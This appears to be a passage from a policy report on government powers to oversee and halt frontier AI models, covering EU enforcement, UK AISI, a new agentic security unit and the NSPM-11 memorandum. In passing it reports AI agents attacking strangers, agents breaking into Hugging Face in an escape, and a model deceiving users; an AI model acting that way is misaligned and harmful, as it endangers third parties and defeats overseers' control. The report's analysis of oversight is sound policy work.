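Testers who find a serious danger may need somebody to stop a release or a test that is already running, as at OpenAI in June. UK AISI has no legal power to do either, and the June executive order doesn't give American officials that power.

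The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to use these powers only since August, so there is little evidence yet of how willing it is to do so, or of whether it could defend such an order in court with so few technical staff.

Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to cases of AI agents going rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit could have been useful in July, when UK AISI had to deal with its own agents attacking strangers. But the unit's investigators would still need Parliament to give them the power to enter a company's offices or order the company to shut down an experiment.

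An authority also needs to know when to use its power. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to write guidelines in advance for which levels of capability or risk should lead to which safeguards or release decisions. They focus on AI systems that automate AI research, since progress there could be very fast.

This idea is sensible but may be hard to carry out. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure self-improvement or loss of control. It also cites the example of a 2022 law requiring reports of serious cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled which incidents counted.

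On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That is longer than the 30 days the federal government may ask for. Companies will object that any power to delay a model could make them lose their lead, but Anthropic evidently thought it could accept a six-week delay. A delay is easier to accept, though, when the company chooses it than when an official imposes it.

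### A memorandum about using AI

NSPM-11 could improve the government's understanding of AI even though its main purpose is to get agencies using the technology. It directs agencies to recruit specialists using special pay powers and to teach existing staff what current models can and can't do. It also makes research into "steerability" and "controllability" a priority, which overlaps with what companies call alignment research.

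In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the plans for more technical talent. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which usually campaigns for stricter rules, so his approval is some evidence in the plans' favor.

But most of the memo concerns adoption. Even the strategy on AI risk and the standard test methods come under the heading "Building Capacity for AI Adoption". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memo as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

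The definitions in the White House text reflect the same priority. "AI incident response" covers systems that perform worse than they should or that lose or leak data, whether through a malfunction or an attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were performing very well, so an agency that followed this definition closely might not treat a similar escape as an AI incident.

Another clause could make a dangerous model harder to withdraw. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system in the middle of an operation. But a developer that discovered its model was deceiving users would also need permission to turn it off.

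*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which Nguyen and Horowitz wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, connects this clause to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

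Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, broadly approves of the memo and thinks it rightly demands both speed and safeguards. He notes that it brings testing into the security agencies, whereas the Biden administration relied on a civilian standards body. He wants Congress to put the safeguards into law and pay for staff, computers and independent evaluation.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He is less sure that people will trust this administration to follow its own accountability rules. He also asks what the United States gains by giving up a leading AI company's talent and technology. The question also applies to monitoring, because partnerships that depend on willing companies will achieve little if the government punishes a company over contract terms.

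The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects to Trump's removal of the framework that came with Biden's memorandum. The framework banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of others and set minimum standards for managing risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that agencies now have to respect people's rights with little guidance on how. It also criticizes the new memorandum for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", since the law protects many noncitizens too.

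The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises "responsible use" but gives no detailed answer to these objections. The memo itself answers them better by forbidding unlawful surveillance, making commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, and calling for a new policy on governing AI by 3 September. That policy could supply the practical guidance EPIC wants. But a classified annex was due on the same day, and secret rules would do little to reassure anyone who distrusts the agencies.

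### What other countries could copy

Most countries have no frontier developer of their own and little to offer one in return for early access to its models. They could still copy much of UK AISI's approach, including its higher salaries, its recruitment from industry, its close ties to the national cyber agency and its practice of publishing. Britain did all this without passing a law. Its initial £100 million and the prime minister's interest are harder to copy.

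The institutes already share some of their methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network with members from nine countries and the European Union. In July the network finished its first joint guide to good practice, and the UK institute showed the other members its Engineering Playbook. Burnham has since offered the UK institute's expertise to other countries.

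They could also share the testing. If the ten members had divided the September workload equally, each would have needed about 13 staff instead of 126. But developers would be unlikely to agree to send an unreleased model to ten governments, because every copy or account gives thieves another way to steal it. It would be safer for one institute to test each model and send the results to the rest, though the others would have to trust that institute's government not to leave anything out.
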